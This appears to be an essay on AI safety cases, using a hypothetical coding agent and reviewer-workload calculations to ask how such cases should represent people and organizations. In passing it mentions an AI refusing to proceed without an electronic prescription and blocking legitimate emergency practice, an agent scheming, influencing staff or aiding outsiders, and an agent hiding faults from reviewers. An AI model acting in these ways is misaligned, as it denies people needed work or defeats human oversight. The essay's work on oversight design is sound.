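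Access also helps less if employees are afraid to talk. In October, OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. According to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed his account and said it remained committed to working with outside assessors. Assessors could look for signs of this fear without settling who is right, by counting how many employees bring them concerns and asking others in confidence why they don't.

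## How could a frontier AI safety case represent people and organizations?

Evidence about an organization strengthens a safety case only if some claim in the case depends on it. A safety case can represent people and organizations in at least five ways. The table applies each to one fact about the coding agent, the number of changes its reviewers have to read.

| Design | What the case would contain |
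|---|---|
| Monitored assumption | "Each reviewer has at most 48 changes a day", and the name of someone who checks |
| Human-based claim | Reviewers catch at least 45% of harmful changes at that workload, with trial results |
| Separate organizational case | A reference to another document that covers staffing and workload |
| Claims from a hazard analysis | The manager slows the agent when reviewers fall behind, with the reasons she might fail to |
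| Claims about the decision-maker | The person who approves the agent can predict what would happen if the review team halved |

### Assumptions that somebody monitors

Writing down an assumption takes little effort and shows readers what the case depends on. It may also be all a developer can do about its customers. Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers supply each model with a component safety case for customers to build on, and say that no frontier developer yet does this. The component case would list the conditions under which its claims hold and what the customer has to do to meet them. Suppliers of railway, car and industrial parts already provide such conditions. For a coding agent, one condition might be that the engineer who gave the agent its task never reviews the result.

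Stating a condition in a safety case is not evidence that people can meet it. A customer might agree to have someone read every change in full, then find that the agent writes more than the customer's staff can read. Authors can also make a case look stronger by listing the claims that are hardest to support as assumptions. If the failure of one assumption would be enough to allow harm, the author should turn that assumption into a claim and find evidence for it.

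### Claims about people in the main argument

The weakness of a human-based claim is that its evidence goes out of date. One defeater that Barrett and colleagues list against their RobotCorp draft is that continued use of the agent may change employees' behavior unpredictably. They rate it as severe and doubt that more evidence could remove it.

The draft has a good rule for keeping evidence current, but the rule covers only the technology. RobotCorp's claim about code oversight applies to one version of the model, with one set of supporting software and permissions. If any of these changes, the agent may only propose code until RobotCorp has repeated its tests. The rule doesn't cover the size of the review team, so RobotCorp could halve the team without repeating any tests. Extending the rule to the team's size and workload would close this gap.

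Claims about users are harder to support than claims about reviewers. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) points out that human factors guidance usually concentrates on trained staff, while AI systems also serve the general public, who adapt to a system and find uses its designers never intended. A company can test 25 reviewers every month, but with millions of users it could at best estimate how many will make a certain mistake and then show what prevents that mistake from causing harm.

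### A separate case that the main case cites

A separate document, such as EUROCONTROL's Human Factors Case, can cover slow-developing problems like fatigue and fading skills that the author of the main case might ignore. This approach fails when the main case relies on a claim that the separate document doesn't establish.

The RobotCorp draft shows how this can happen. It assigns half of the allowed risk to human malice and a quarter to ordinary mistakes, but leaves both to separate safety cases that the team did not write. This was reasonable for a 12-week trial of a method, but in a real company, three-quarters of the allowed risk would depend on missing documents.

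Two separate cases can also both miss a danger. When Barrett and colleagues compared their draft with British government guidance on threats from employees, they were surprised to find that the draft left out an agent that influences staff or helps an outsider get into RobotCorp's systems. Whoever wrote the malice case could have assumed that the scheming case covered these dangers, and vice versa. Feakins and colleagues similarly object to writing a separate case for one stage of a model's development, since it can hide how decisions at different stages affect each other.

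The main case should repeat the exact claim it borrows from the organizational case, with its date and conditions. For example, "the organizational case showed in March that 25 reviewers could handle 1,000 changes a day" is more useful than "see the organizational case" because a reader in September can check whether the claim still holds.

### The BIG argument

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) proposes a structure for connecting separate arguments. BIG stands for balanced (weighing safety against other ethical aims), integrated (connecting technical claims with social ones) and grounded (building on established safety practice).

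It has four linked modules. The ethics module, at the top, concerns whether the benefits, risks and limits on people's freedom are fairly shared. It depends on a system module, which covers the whole product or service in its setting. The system module depends in turn on two modules about the AI models inside the system, one for single-purpose models and one for general-purpose models.

A safety case would represent organizations mainly in its system module. On a partly autonomous passenger ferry, for example, the number of crew affects whether people can step in to help the automation. Habli and colleagues also warn that human oversight is weaker in organizations where staff don't feel safe disagreeing with an AI system.

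Another of their examples comes from intensive care. Nurses are supposed to have a written prescription before they give a drug through a drip, but in an emergency a doctor may give the order verbally and write the prescription later. An AI system that refused to continue without an electronic prescription would prevent this useful adjustment. A developer could discover the problem only by studying how the hospital works in practice.

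The ethics module rules out arrangements in which some people bear the risk and get none of the benefit. RobotCorp's customers may employ such people. A mistake by the coding agent could hurt the workers next to the robot, while RobotCorp keeps the savings on programming.

None of the four modules covers the company that develops the model. The module for general-purpose models relies on evaluations, outside audits and attempts to break the safeguards, so it has no obvious place for a claim that the developer would delay a release when reviewers fall behind.

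Habli and colleagues attach markers to steps in a safety argument, and each marker links to a separate argument about how much confidence that step deserves. These linked arguments could cover the people and organizations involved. For example, if a case cites a trial in which reviewers caught half the planted faults, the linked argument could address who planted the faults, whether reviewers knew the trial date, and whether anyone's bonus depended on the result.

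This suggests that organizational evidence has two uses. Having enough reviewers directly reduces the number of harmful changes that get through. Protecting employees who report bad results gives readers a reason to believe the rest of the evidence, though it doesn't stop any particular change.

### Safety culture in self-driving cases

Self-driving companies already include their own organizations in safety cases. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, first published in 2020, calls for a safety case and lists topics it should address, including safety culture. It also calls for safety performance indicators. Each indicator is a measurement tied to a particular claim, with a threshold. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the company has to reconsider the claim. Barrett and colleagues write that UL 4600 also requires a company to re-evaluate a system after modifying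 it.

Aurora, which develops self-driving trucks, published the framework of its safety case in 2021. The top claim is that its vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. The five supporting claims are that the vehicles are proficient, fail-safe, continuously improving and resilient, and that the enterprise behind them is trustworthy. The last claim covers safety culture. Uber's self-driving unit, which Aurora bought in 2021, had used the same five headings after the fatal crash in Tempe.

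Aurora's framework shows that a company can include its own culture in its safety case. But Aurora published the claims without the evidence, so outsiders can't judge whether the company deserves trust. "Trustworthy" is also too general to measure. It would be much easier to check a claim that any employee can have the trucks taken off the road, supported by records of what happened when somebody tried. That claim would also have a clear place in the safety argument, because a truck with a newly discovered fault is dangerous until somebody stops it.

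### Claims from a hazard analysis

Whoever writes a safety case still has to decide which claims about people to include. *Combining GSN and STPA for Safety Arguments* (Hirata and Nadjm-Tehrani, 2019) shows how to derive a safety case from an STPA hazard analysis. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is a way of drawing an argument as a diagram, with claims in boxes that lead down to evidence.

Their example is a computer that controls the doors of a train. The top claim is that the controller poses no unacceptable risk of three kinds of accident, such as a closing door hitting a passenger. As in Mylius's structure for an AI company, lower claims cover the hazards, the unsafe control actions and their causes, such as a sensor that fails to detect a person in the doorway. The argument ends in requirements, such as that the sensor must have less than a 1% chance of failing in a year.

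An analyst can reverse an unsafe control action to get a safety constraint. For example, "the computer closes the door on a passenger" becomes "the computer must not close the door while a passenger is in the doorway". Hirata and Nadjm-Tehrani instead keep the unsafe actions as claims to be dealt with, because the analyst needs them in the next step of STPA, which is to look for their causes.

No person operates the doors in that example, but the same method works for a manager. One unsafe action would be failing to slow the coding agent when its reviewers fall behind. She might not know about the backlog, or she might expect to lose her bonus if the agent produces less. The safety case would then need claims that she sees the backlog every morning and that her bonus doesn't depend on the agent's output. This design includes people who never work on the code and gives the reason for including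 them.

Bloomfield and Rushby provide some support for starting with hazards. They write that no modern aircraft accident came from a failure to verify that a system met its requirements. They trace these accidents to failures in an earlier step, checking that the safety requirements covered all the hazards, and sometimes from there to failures in the wider organization. If AI is similar, the most dangerous gap in a safety case will often be a claim nobody thought to include.

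The main drawback is size. Even the train doors have 13 unsafe control actions, plus three safe ones that become dangerous if the controller doesn't follow them. Hirata and Nadjm-Tehrani expected dozens of diagrams for the doors. Carlucci and colleagues generated about 250 scenarios for their AI developer, which could mean hundreds of diagrams, too many for any executive to read.

The pattern also assumes that STPA has found the hazards that matter. Its argument stops at the requirements, so engineers still have to show that the train meets them. Similarly, the company would still have to collect evidence that the manager sees the backlog and acts on it.

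### Claims about the person who decides

A complete and accurate safety case may still reach someone who doesn't understand it. Barrett and colleagues think this is becoming more likely as companies hurry their decisions and use AI to write documents. They identify four things that a decision-maker needs to understand, which they call objects of understanding:

- the safety argument and its evidence;
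- the system and the setting in which it works;
- the decision, including what happens if it is wrong;
- why this is the right decision to consider.

The last one can undermine the other three. An executive might understand every detail of the case for a coding agent without asking whether training the company's programmers would have been enough.

Barrett and colleagues want the decision-maker to write a Personal Understanding Statement, a small safety case whose top claim is that she understands enough to make this decision. For each of the four objects, she has to show that she can reason about it, explain it, predict the effect of changes, challenge it and revise it. She also states which parts she understands herself, which she takes on trust and why, and which she doesn't understand. For each gap, she records whether her decision depends on it.

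They designed tests to check these abilities. In one, an expert plants errors in an analysis for the decision-maker to find. In another, the decision-maker predicts what would happen if the company lost half its overseers. She also has to describe the system's risks in a page that a production-line worker could understand.

Barrett and colleagues did not run the tests, so nobody knows whether they are practical or whether passing them leads to better decisions. Four team members each worked on one object, and none tried to show an understanding of all four. Still, drafting the statements made them admit gaps in their understanding. The member who worked on the decision reported no understanding of how the team had arrived at the top claim's limit of 1 in 10,000, even though the decision depended on that figure. The member who worked on the system was unsure how overseers would behave under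 pressure to work faster.

The proposed marking is weak in places because the decision-maker would mark some of her own answers and the project group would judge others by consensus. An independent examiner would be more convincing, especially if the project group wants approval.

Understanding a risk also doesn't make someone willing to act on it. RobotCorp's decision-maker is the head of product development, and the decision's stated purpose is to speed up product development. The draft treats this person as part of the environment, so it contains no claim that they would be free to refuse. In the disasters Kroll and colleagues studied, where organizations usually knew about the danger, a claim about incentives might have helped more than a test of understanding.

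### A complete argument for the coding agent

The five designs can be combined. The argument below concerns a company that uses a coding agent on its own codebase. A developer's current rules might not require a safety case for this use. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* assesses systemic risks from models OpenAI has released and, in some cases, from internal use where the risk comes from getting around oversight. It might therefore not cover an ordinary but serious fault in internal code.

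As before, the company has 25 reviewers and the agent writes 1,000 changes a day. These numbers are invented, and a real safety case would also have to justify the limit in the top claim.

- Top claim: over the next three months, on average no more than one harmful change a day reaches the company's shared code.
  - Monitored assumption: no more than 1 in 100 of the agent's changes is harmful. The company estimates the rate every week from faults found before and after merging.
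  - Automated checking: software stops at least 90% of the harmful changes that reviewers miss. This claim needs its own evidence and defeaters.
  - Reviewer detection: reviewers catch at least 45% of harmful changes.
    - Evidence: they caught 200 of 400 planted changes during normal work, without knowing which were planted.
    - Strongest defeater: the agent may hide faults better than the testers who planted them.
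    - Leading indicator: the share of planted changes caught each month.
    - The case reopens if: the share falls below 45%, or the company changes the model, its tools or its permissions.
  - Workload: no reviewer has more than 48 changes a day.
    - Evidence: logs show queue lengths and reading times, including on the busiest days.
    - Strongest defeater: the hardest changes may all go to the one person who knows the oldest code.
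    - Leading indicator: the highest number of changes any reviewer receives in a day.
    - The case reopens if: the number goes above 48. The manager starts slowing the agent at 44.
  - Authority to stop: a named safety officer can suspend the agent's right to merge code within 10 minutes of a severe alert, without asking the product team.
    - Evidence: the officer has met the limit in unannounced drills and in real suspensions.
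    - Strongest defeater: the officer may hesitate when a suspension would delay an important product.
    - Leading indicator: the time from alert to suspension, and how often executives reverse the officer's decisions.
    - The case reopens if: a suspension takes longer than 10 minutes, an executive reverses one without giving a safety reason, or the officer starts reporting to someone else.
  - Staffing: at least 21 trained reviewers work every day.
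    - Evidence: the rota matches the log of who reviewed code.
    - Strongest defeater: several reviewers may resign together, and training replacements takes months.
    - Leading indicator: the number of trained reserves, and the amount of overtime.
    - The case reopens if: fewer than 21 reviewers are at work, or fewer than three reserves remain.
  - Independence from release targets: reviewers, their manager and the safety officer get no reward for meeting a release date.
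    - Evidence: the company's pay and promotion rules, and confidential interviews with staff.
    - Strongest defeater: they may all own shares that gain value when the company releases a product.
    - Leading indicator: how much more often reviewers wrongly dismiss warnings in the weeks before a release than at other times.
    - The case reopens if: the difference exceeds five percentage points, or the company changes its pay rules.

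The safety case still needs an argument for why these claims support the top-level claim. At the highest permitted workload, 25 reviewers receive 1,200 changes a day, of which 12 are harmful. The reviewers catch 45% of the harmful changes, leaving 6.6, and the software stops 90% of those. On average, about 0.7 harmful changes a day reach the shared code, which is within the limit.

The staffing limit comes from the same calculation, because 21 reviewers who each check 48 changes a day can handle 1,000 changes. The size of the trial also matters, because catching 200 of 400 planted changes supports a detection rate of at least 45% with 95% confidence, whereas catching 20 of 40 would not support even 40%.

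If the claim about authority is true, it limits how long a run of harmful changes can continue after somebody notices it. Independence from release targets mostly affects confidence in the other evidence. For example, if a manager's bonus depends on a launch, readers have less reason to believe her staffing figures.

### When the agent writes twice as much

Suppose the agent's output grows by 5% a week while the review team stays the same size. The detection rates below come from the earlier workload calculation, and the last column includes the automated check:

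| Changes a day | Changes per reviewer | Share of harmful changes that reviewers catch | Harmful changes a day reaching shared code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 40 | 50% | 0.5 |
| 1,200 | 48 | 45% | 0.7 |
| 1,625 | 65 | 38% | 1.0 |
| 2,000 | 80 | 35% | 1.3 |

The workload claim fails in the fourth week and the top claim in the tenth, so the company has about six weeks to act. The staffing claim stays true throughout because all 25 reviewers are still at work, so a case with only that claim would give no warning.

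The wording of the top claim also matters. Reviewers and software together stop 95% of harmful changes at the start and 93.5% after output doubles. A top claim that the company stops at least 90% would still be true, even though more than twice as many harmful changes reach the shared code.

The company would need 42 reviewers to bring each one's load back to 48 changes a day, but about 1.1 harmful changes a day would still get through, because twice as many arrive. To meet the top claim, it would need 50 reviewers, or it could limit the agent to 1,200 changes a day.

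The table is based on the assumption that the software still stops 90% of what reviewers miss. The true rate could be higher, since hurried reviewers may miss simple faults that software finds easily. The company should therefore measure the rate again at the new workload.

A new model could double the agent's output overnight, leaving no time to react. The company could borrow RobotCorp's rule and limit the new version to proposing changes until reviewers have repeated the trial. Before restoring the agent's right to merge, the company could ask the decision-maker to predict how doubled output would affect each claim. If she thinks the case still holds because all 25 reviewers are still at work, she doesn't yet understand it well enough to approve the model.

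## Does a wider boundary make a safety case more reliable?

Most of the claims in the coding agent's safety case are about people. Leveson's work is much of the reason for including them, but she has also argued against basing regulation on safety cases. MIT Energy Initiative's *risk management in the oil and gas industry* supports both positions. It repeats her view that management's commitment to safety matters most, but also warns of a "Paperwork Culture", in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe and spend little time making it safe. The positions are compatible because an organization that can cause an accident can also write a misleading safety case.

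### Leveson's objections

After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, many people suggested that the United States adopt safety cases for offshore drilling. Leveson, who advised the presidential commission on the spill, opposed this in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). She later summarised her reasons in *NYTimes* (2014), a message to a mailing list for safety engineers.

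One objection is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a conclusion one already holds. People whose job is to argue that a system is safe tend to find reasons why it is, and reviewers are prone to the same mistake. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports that researchers have shown a safety case free of this bias to be extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to produce. Les Chambers, an engineer who had written a railway safety case, argued on the same mailing list that every system of regulation has this weakness if the company supplies the evidence. Staff can hold a required review and write it up well without finding anything. Leveson answered that companies required to follow a set process can't choose which evidence to show. The 737 MAX supports Chambers's argument, because Boeing's assumptions about pilots were consistent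 with the regulator's guidance.

Leveson also doubts that regulators have the expertise to judge safety cases. Each company can argue in its own way, so a regulator needs staff who can judge any argument. She recalls a European regulator who accepted companies' probability calculations because the systems were too complex for his staff to understand, and who could not tell her how he knew the calculations were reasonable. The number of inspectors matters too. By her figures, Britain had about as many offshore inspectors as rigs, and Norway had about 100 specialists for 105 installations. The United States had about 60 inspectors for 3,500 installations, or one for every 58. A wider boundary makes it harder to find enough qualified staff, because an AI regulator would need people who can judge staffing and incentives as well as machine learning.

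Her third objection is that engineers often write the safety case after finishing the design, too late to change much. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, defends safety cases but accepts that this happens. He wants engineers to look for reasons the argument might be wrong each time they add a level to it, while the design can still change.

### Do safety cases work?

In her 2011 paper, Leveson also claimed that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, Wilkinson objects that she gave no source and that published North Sea data do not support the claim. He helped develop Britain's offshore safety-case rules in the 1990s, so he isn't neutral. But Leveson herself later wrote that linking countries' accident rates to their style of regulation is "dicey at best". That warning also weakens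 her argument that civil aviation has an excellent record without safety cases.

In support of safety cases, Zotov (2021) writes in *Moving From SMS to Safety Case* that the North Sea's recurring major accidents stopped once safety cases were introduced. Other things changed over the same years, and major accidents are too rare to show whether safety cases were the reason. Suppose 100 platforms have one major accident between them every ten years, and safety cases halve that rate. Over 20 years, the expected number falls from two to one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

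Wilkinson cites a 2003 literature review in which Vectra Group found good support for the view that safety cases improve how companies identify and control hazards. Some companies had never examined their operations so systematically. Opinions were mixed on whether safety cases improve safety culture. However, the review covered perceived benefits, which are weaker evidence than a measured reduction in risk.

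Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, in *Safety Cases*, admit that there is "little empirical evidence" of what safety cases achieve. All three work on safety-case methods, which makes the admission somewhat more credible. They reject the claim that engineers write safety cases only at the end, but take confirmation bias seriously. Few safety activities have good evidence behind them, so they think researchers should ask whether safety cases are better than the alternatives, and in what circumstances. The comparison matters because money spent on a safety case probably comes out of other safety work.

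Widening the boundary of a safety case leaves less time for other work, such as testing the model. Nobody seems to have compared wide and narrow safety cases for the same system. Before deploying an agent, a developer could ask one team to write a wide case and another to write a narrow one, then count how many later problems each team predicted and how many of its predicted problems never occurred. Habli and colleagues expect companies to resist paying for such duplication and consider case studies of real projects more feasible. For now, the main evidence for widening the boundary comes from accidents whose causes the original analyses left out. Researchers chose these cases because accidents had happened, so the cases can't show how often a wider analysis would have been wasted effort.

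### Where should the boundary stop?

The reviewers depend on a manager, who depends on executives, who watch investors and competitors. Any stopping point can therefore look arbitrary. Hawkins advises authors to concentrate on challenges that could threaten the safety case and to ignore trivial ones. By the same reasoning, an author should include a person or organization within the boundary only if a plausible change in it would make a safety claim false and no claim already in the case would reveal the problem in time.

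| Element | Plausible change | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | Their workload doubles, and too many harmful changes get through | Include |
| Executive above the safety officer | The executive reverses a suspension, and harmful changes continue | Include |
| Finance department | It freezes hiring, and reviewers who leave are not replaced | Leave out, because the staffing claim fails while there is still time to slow the agent |
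| Competitor | It releases a better model, and managers want more output | Leave out if the workload limit holds, but include if company policy lets managers relax safeguards in response |
| Office landlord | It raises the rent | Leave out |

The second half of the test keeps the boundary from expanding indefinitely, but it depends on the warning arriving in time. If the finance department could dismiss ten reviewers overnight without telling the manager, the warning might come too late, and the department's power to dismiss them would belong in the safety case.

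Deciding which changes are plausible still takes judgement. The Nimrod's safety-case team already believed the aircraft was safe, so they would probably have found few changes plausible. Reviewers, and people who depend on their work, should therefore propose changes too. The test makes disagreements about the boundary easier to settle because anyone who wants to add an element has to name the claim it could overturn.

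### Does weak evidence about people dilute strong evidence about the model?

A developer could use vague organizational evidence to make up for a poor technical result. If its reviewers caught only 30% of planted faults, it might add ten pages on its commitment to safety. Hawkins's method would prevent this by dividing the safety case into separate, linked arguments. The risk argument includes only what plays a direct part in the causal chain leading to a hazard. Confidence arguments give reasons to trust particular pieces of the risk argument, and operational arguments show that people run the system as its designers assumed. He warns that mixing these arguments produces long, rambling documents that obscure the risk.

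In the coding agent's safety case, the reviewers' workload would go in an operational argument that the risk argument relies on. Protection for staff who report bad test results would go in a confidence argument. The case would leave out the ten pages on commitment, because they don't support any particular claim.

Widening the boundary can also make a good safety case look worse by lowering the overall confidence it reports. Suppose a developer is 95% confident in its claims about the model and 70% confident that its reviewers will perform as required. If safety depends on both, and the two judgements are independent, the developer's overall confidence is about 67%. Leaving out the reviewers would raise the figure to 95% only by assuming that they always perform as required.

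Separate arguments can share a weakness, however. Hobbs, Joyce and Lapenna (2025) point out in *Enhancing Sensitivity Analysis in a Safety Case Argument* that the usual tree diagram does not show how one factor can undermine several branches. For example, the same overworked team might review the agent's changes and maintain the automated check. At present, 0.5 harmful changes a day get past both. If only the reviewers' detection rate fell, from 50% to 35%, the figure would be 0.65. If only the automated check's rate fell, from 90% to 82%, it would be 0.9. Both figures are within the limit of one a day, but if both rates fell, about 1.2 would get through. The safety case's author can catch this by listing every claim that depends on each team.

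### Can a company certify its own culture?

Developers also run most of the tests on their own models, so claims about the organization are not the only ones that rely on self-assessment. But outsiders with access to a model can repeat a test, and they can't easily check what happened in a year of management meetings. Even an honest company may be wrong about itself. *Probative Blindness* describes historical cases where people's beliefs about safety did not match reality, and calls the problem a misuse of "good engineers with good intentions".

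Wilkinson's remedy is for a regulator to challenge the safety case rigorously. He thinks British and Australian offshore regulators have had higher status and pay than American ones. The challenge only works if the regulator can see the evidence and isn't too easily persuaded. Tests that outsiders design, such as planted faults and surprise drills, reduce the need for persuasion.

These remedies cover what people do, but there is still no good way to certify culture in general. The safest policy is to let signs of fear or concealment lower a reader's confidence in the rest of the case, but not to let a developer justify a more dangerous use of its model by describing its culture as healthy.

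### Will users and reviewers get the blame?

If a safety case names reviewers as a safeguard, the company may find it easier to blame them after an accident. But leaving people out doesn't protect them. Uber had no adequate account of how its safety driver would stay attentive, and she still faced criminal charges. A wider case could offer some protection if every claim about a reviewer or user came with a claim about whoever controls that person's working conditions. If a reviewer missed a fault on a day with 80 changes to read, the limit of 48 would show that the manager should have slowed the agent. The employer could still dismiss the reviewer, but there would be a record in the reviewer's favour.

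Users are harder to protect because a developer can define safe use as following the instructions. Hawkins's worked example is a safety case for an insulin pump, which covers only "routine use" as described in the user's guide. For people who might use the pump differently, he cites training and independent audits. For those who might modify it, he cites tests showing that it is tamper-proof. The tamper-proof design is the better safeguard because it doesn't depend on what the patient does. An AI developer with millions of users can't train or audit them all, so a claim that they will follow the instructions would mainly help the developer assign blame for an accident.

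### A narrow case with separate rules for the organization

A regulator could instead ask for a technical safety case and regulate the organization through a licence or safety-management rules. Britain's nuclear regulator similarly uses a licence condition to require companies to control reorganizations, although it also expects the safety case to include claims about human actions.

Rules work well for familiar tasks. Aviation software follows a standard that sets 71 objectives for the most critical programs, with no documented argument that they are enough (Rushby, 2016). Rushby says the standard "seems to work", since no aircraft incidents have come from errors in implementing the software, though several have come from faulty requirements. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* compares writing a standard to building a generic safety case for a whole class of systems.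 That makes sense if the systems are alike. Leveson praises SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety program, which has an outstanding record without safety cases. Wilkinson replies that the Navy has only a few types of submarine, all run by one organization, while oil platforms vary in design, equipment and ownership.

Safety cases have an advantage over guidelines for unfamiliar systems. According to *Understanding and Evaluating Assurance Cases*, a NASA report, they can in principle fit a particular system more closely and adapt faster. Habli and colleagues discuss a model in which more novel problems and solutions require more extensive argument and evidence, and more independent review. They suggest that a more rigorous argument might do little to make an aircraft's conventional wheel brakes safer but might reduce accidents with software that taxis an aircraft by itself, although nobody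 had tested either prediction.

For AI developers, separate rules are better for requirements that don't depend on the model, such as whistleblower protection, deadlines for reporting incidents and a duty to name someone who can stop a model. Inspectors can check these requirements, and a company can't avoid them by leaving them out of its safety case. The safety case is better for requirements that depend on the particular system, such as the number of reviewers. A licence that asked for "enough reviewers" would be vague, and one that asked for 25 would be wrong for the next agent.

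Assessing the organization separately from the technical system risks leaving a gap between the two assessments. An inspector might approve the review team in January, and the agent might be approved in March on a safety case that relies on that inspection. If the agent's output doubled in April, the company could still satisfy its licence while the technical case relied on reviewers who could no longer keep up. The technical case therefore has to state the workload it depends on, and the regulator has to be told when the company exceeds it.

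Regulators can combine fixed rules with goals that companies meet in their own way. Wilkinson notes that Lord Cullen, who led the inquiry into the 1988 Piper Alpha oil platform disaster, recommended this combination. Leveson's experience is a good reason to keep the rules. After her paper appeared, she heard from many people in government and industry, and concluded that some companies promoting safety cases wanted to avoid rigorous procedures and save money.

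### Is there time for either?

The Nimrod's safety case took nearly four years, but an AI developer may replace its model within months. Regulation can be even slower. The US aviation regulator took 23 years to adopt a working group's revision of its rule on system safety assessments.

One proposal would turn successful AI safety arguments into hard standards that other developers can follow. Feakins and colleagues object that this would make a flexible method rigid. Their objection is strongest for claims about a new model's abilities. It is weaker for a standard way to count reviewers' workload, which could stay useful through many models.

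A developer can also reuse work from its own earlier safety cases. Suppose a full safety case takes 12 weeks, including five for organizational claims, and a new model arrives every eight weeks. The developer couldn't finish a case from scratch before the next model arrived. If four of the five weeks of organizational work and half of the other seven weeks of work still hold, an update takes four and a half weeks. The developer loses this advantage if it has reorganized the review team in the meantime, or if the new model changes how reviewers work.

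The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case collects evidence throughout development. But Greenblatt's priority seems right for a team with only two weeks. The team should find out how many planted faults the reviewers catch, and whether anyone can stop the agent, before it diagrams the safety case.

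If there isn't time even for that, the company can delay the release or limit the agent to proposing changes. Either option is harder to argue for in a narrow case, because its authors treat the release date as part of the environment. A wide case includes the manager who set the date, so its authors can record that her schedule leaves a safety claim without evidence.
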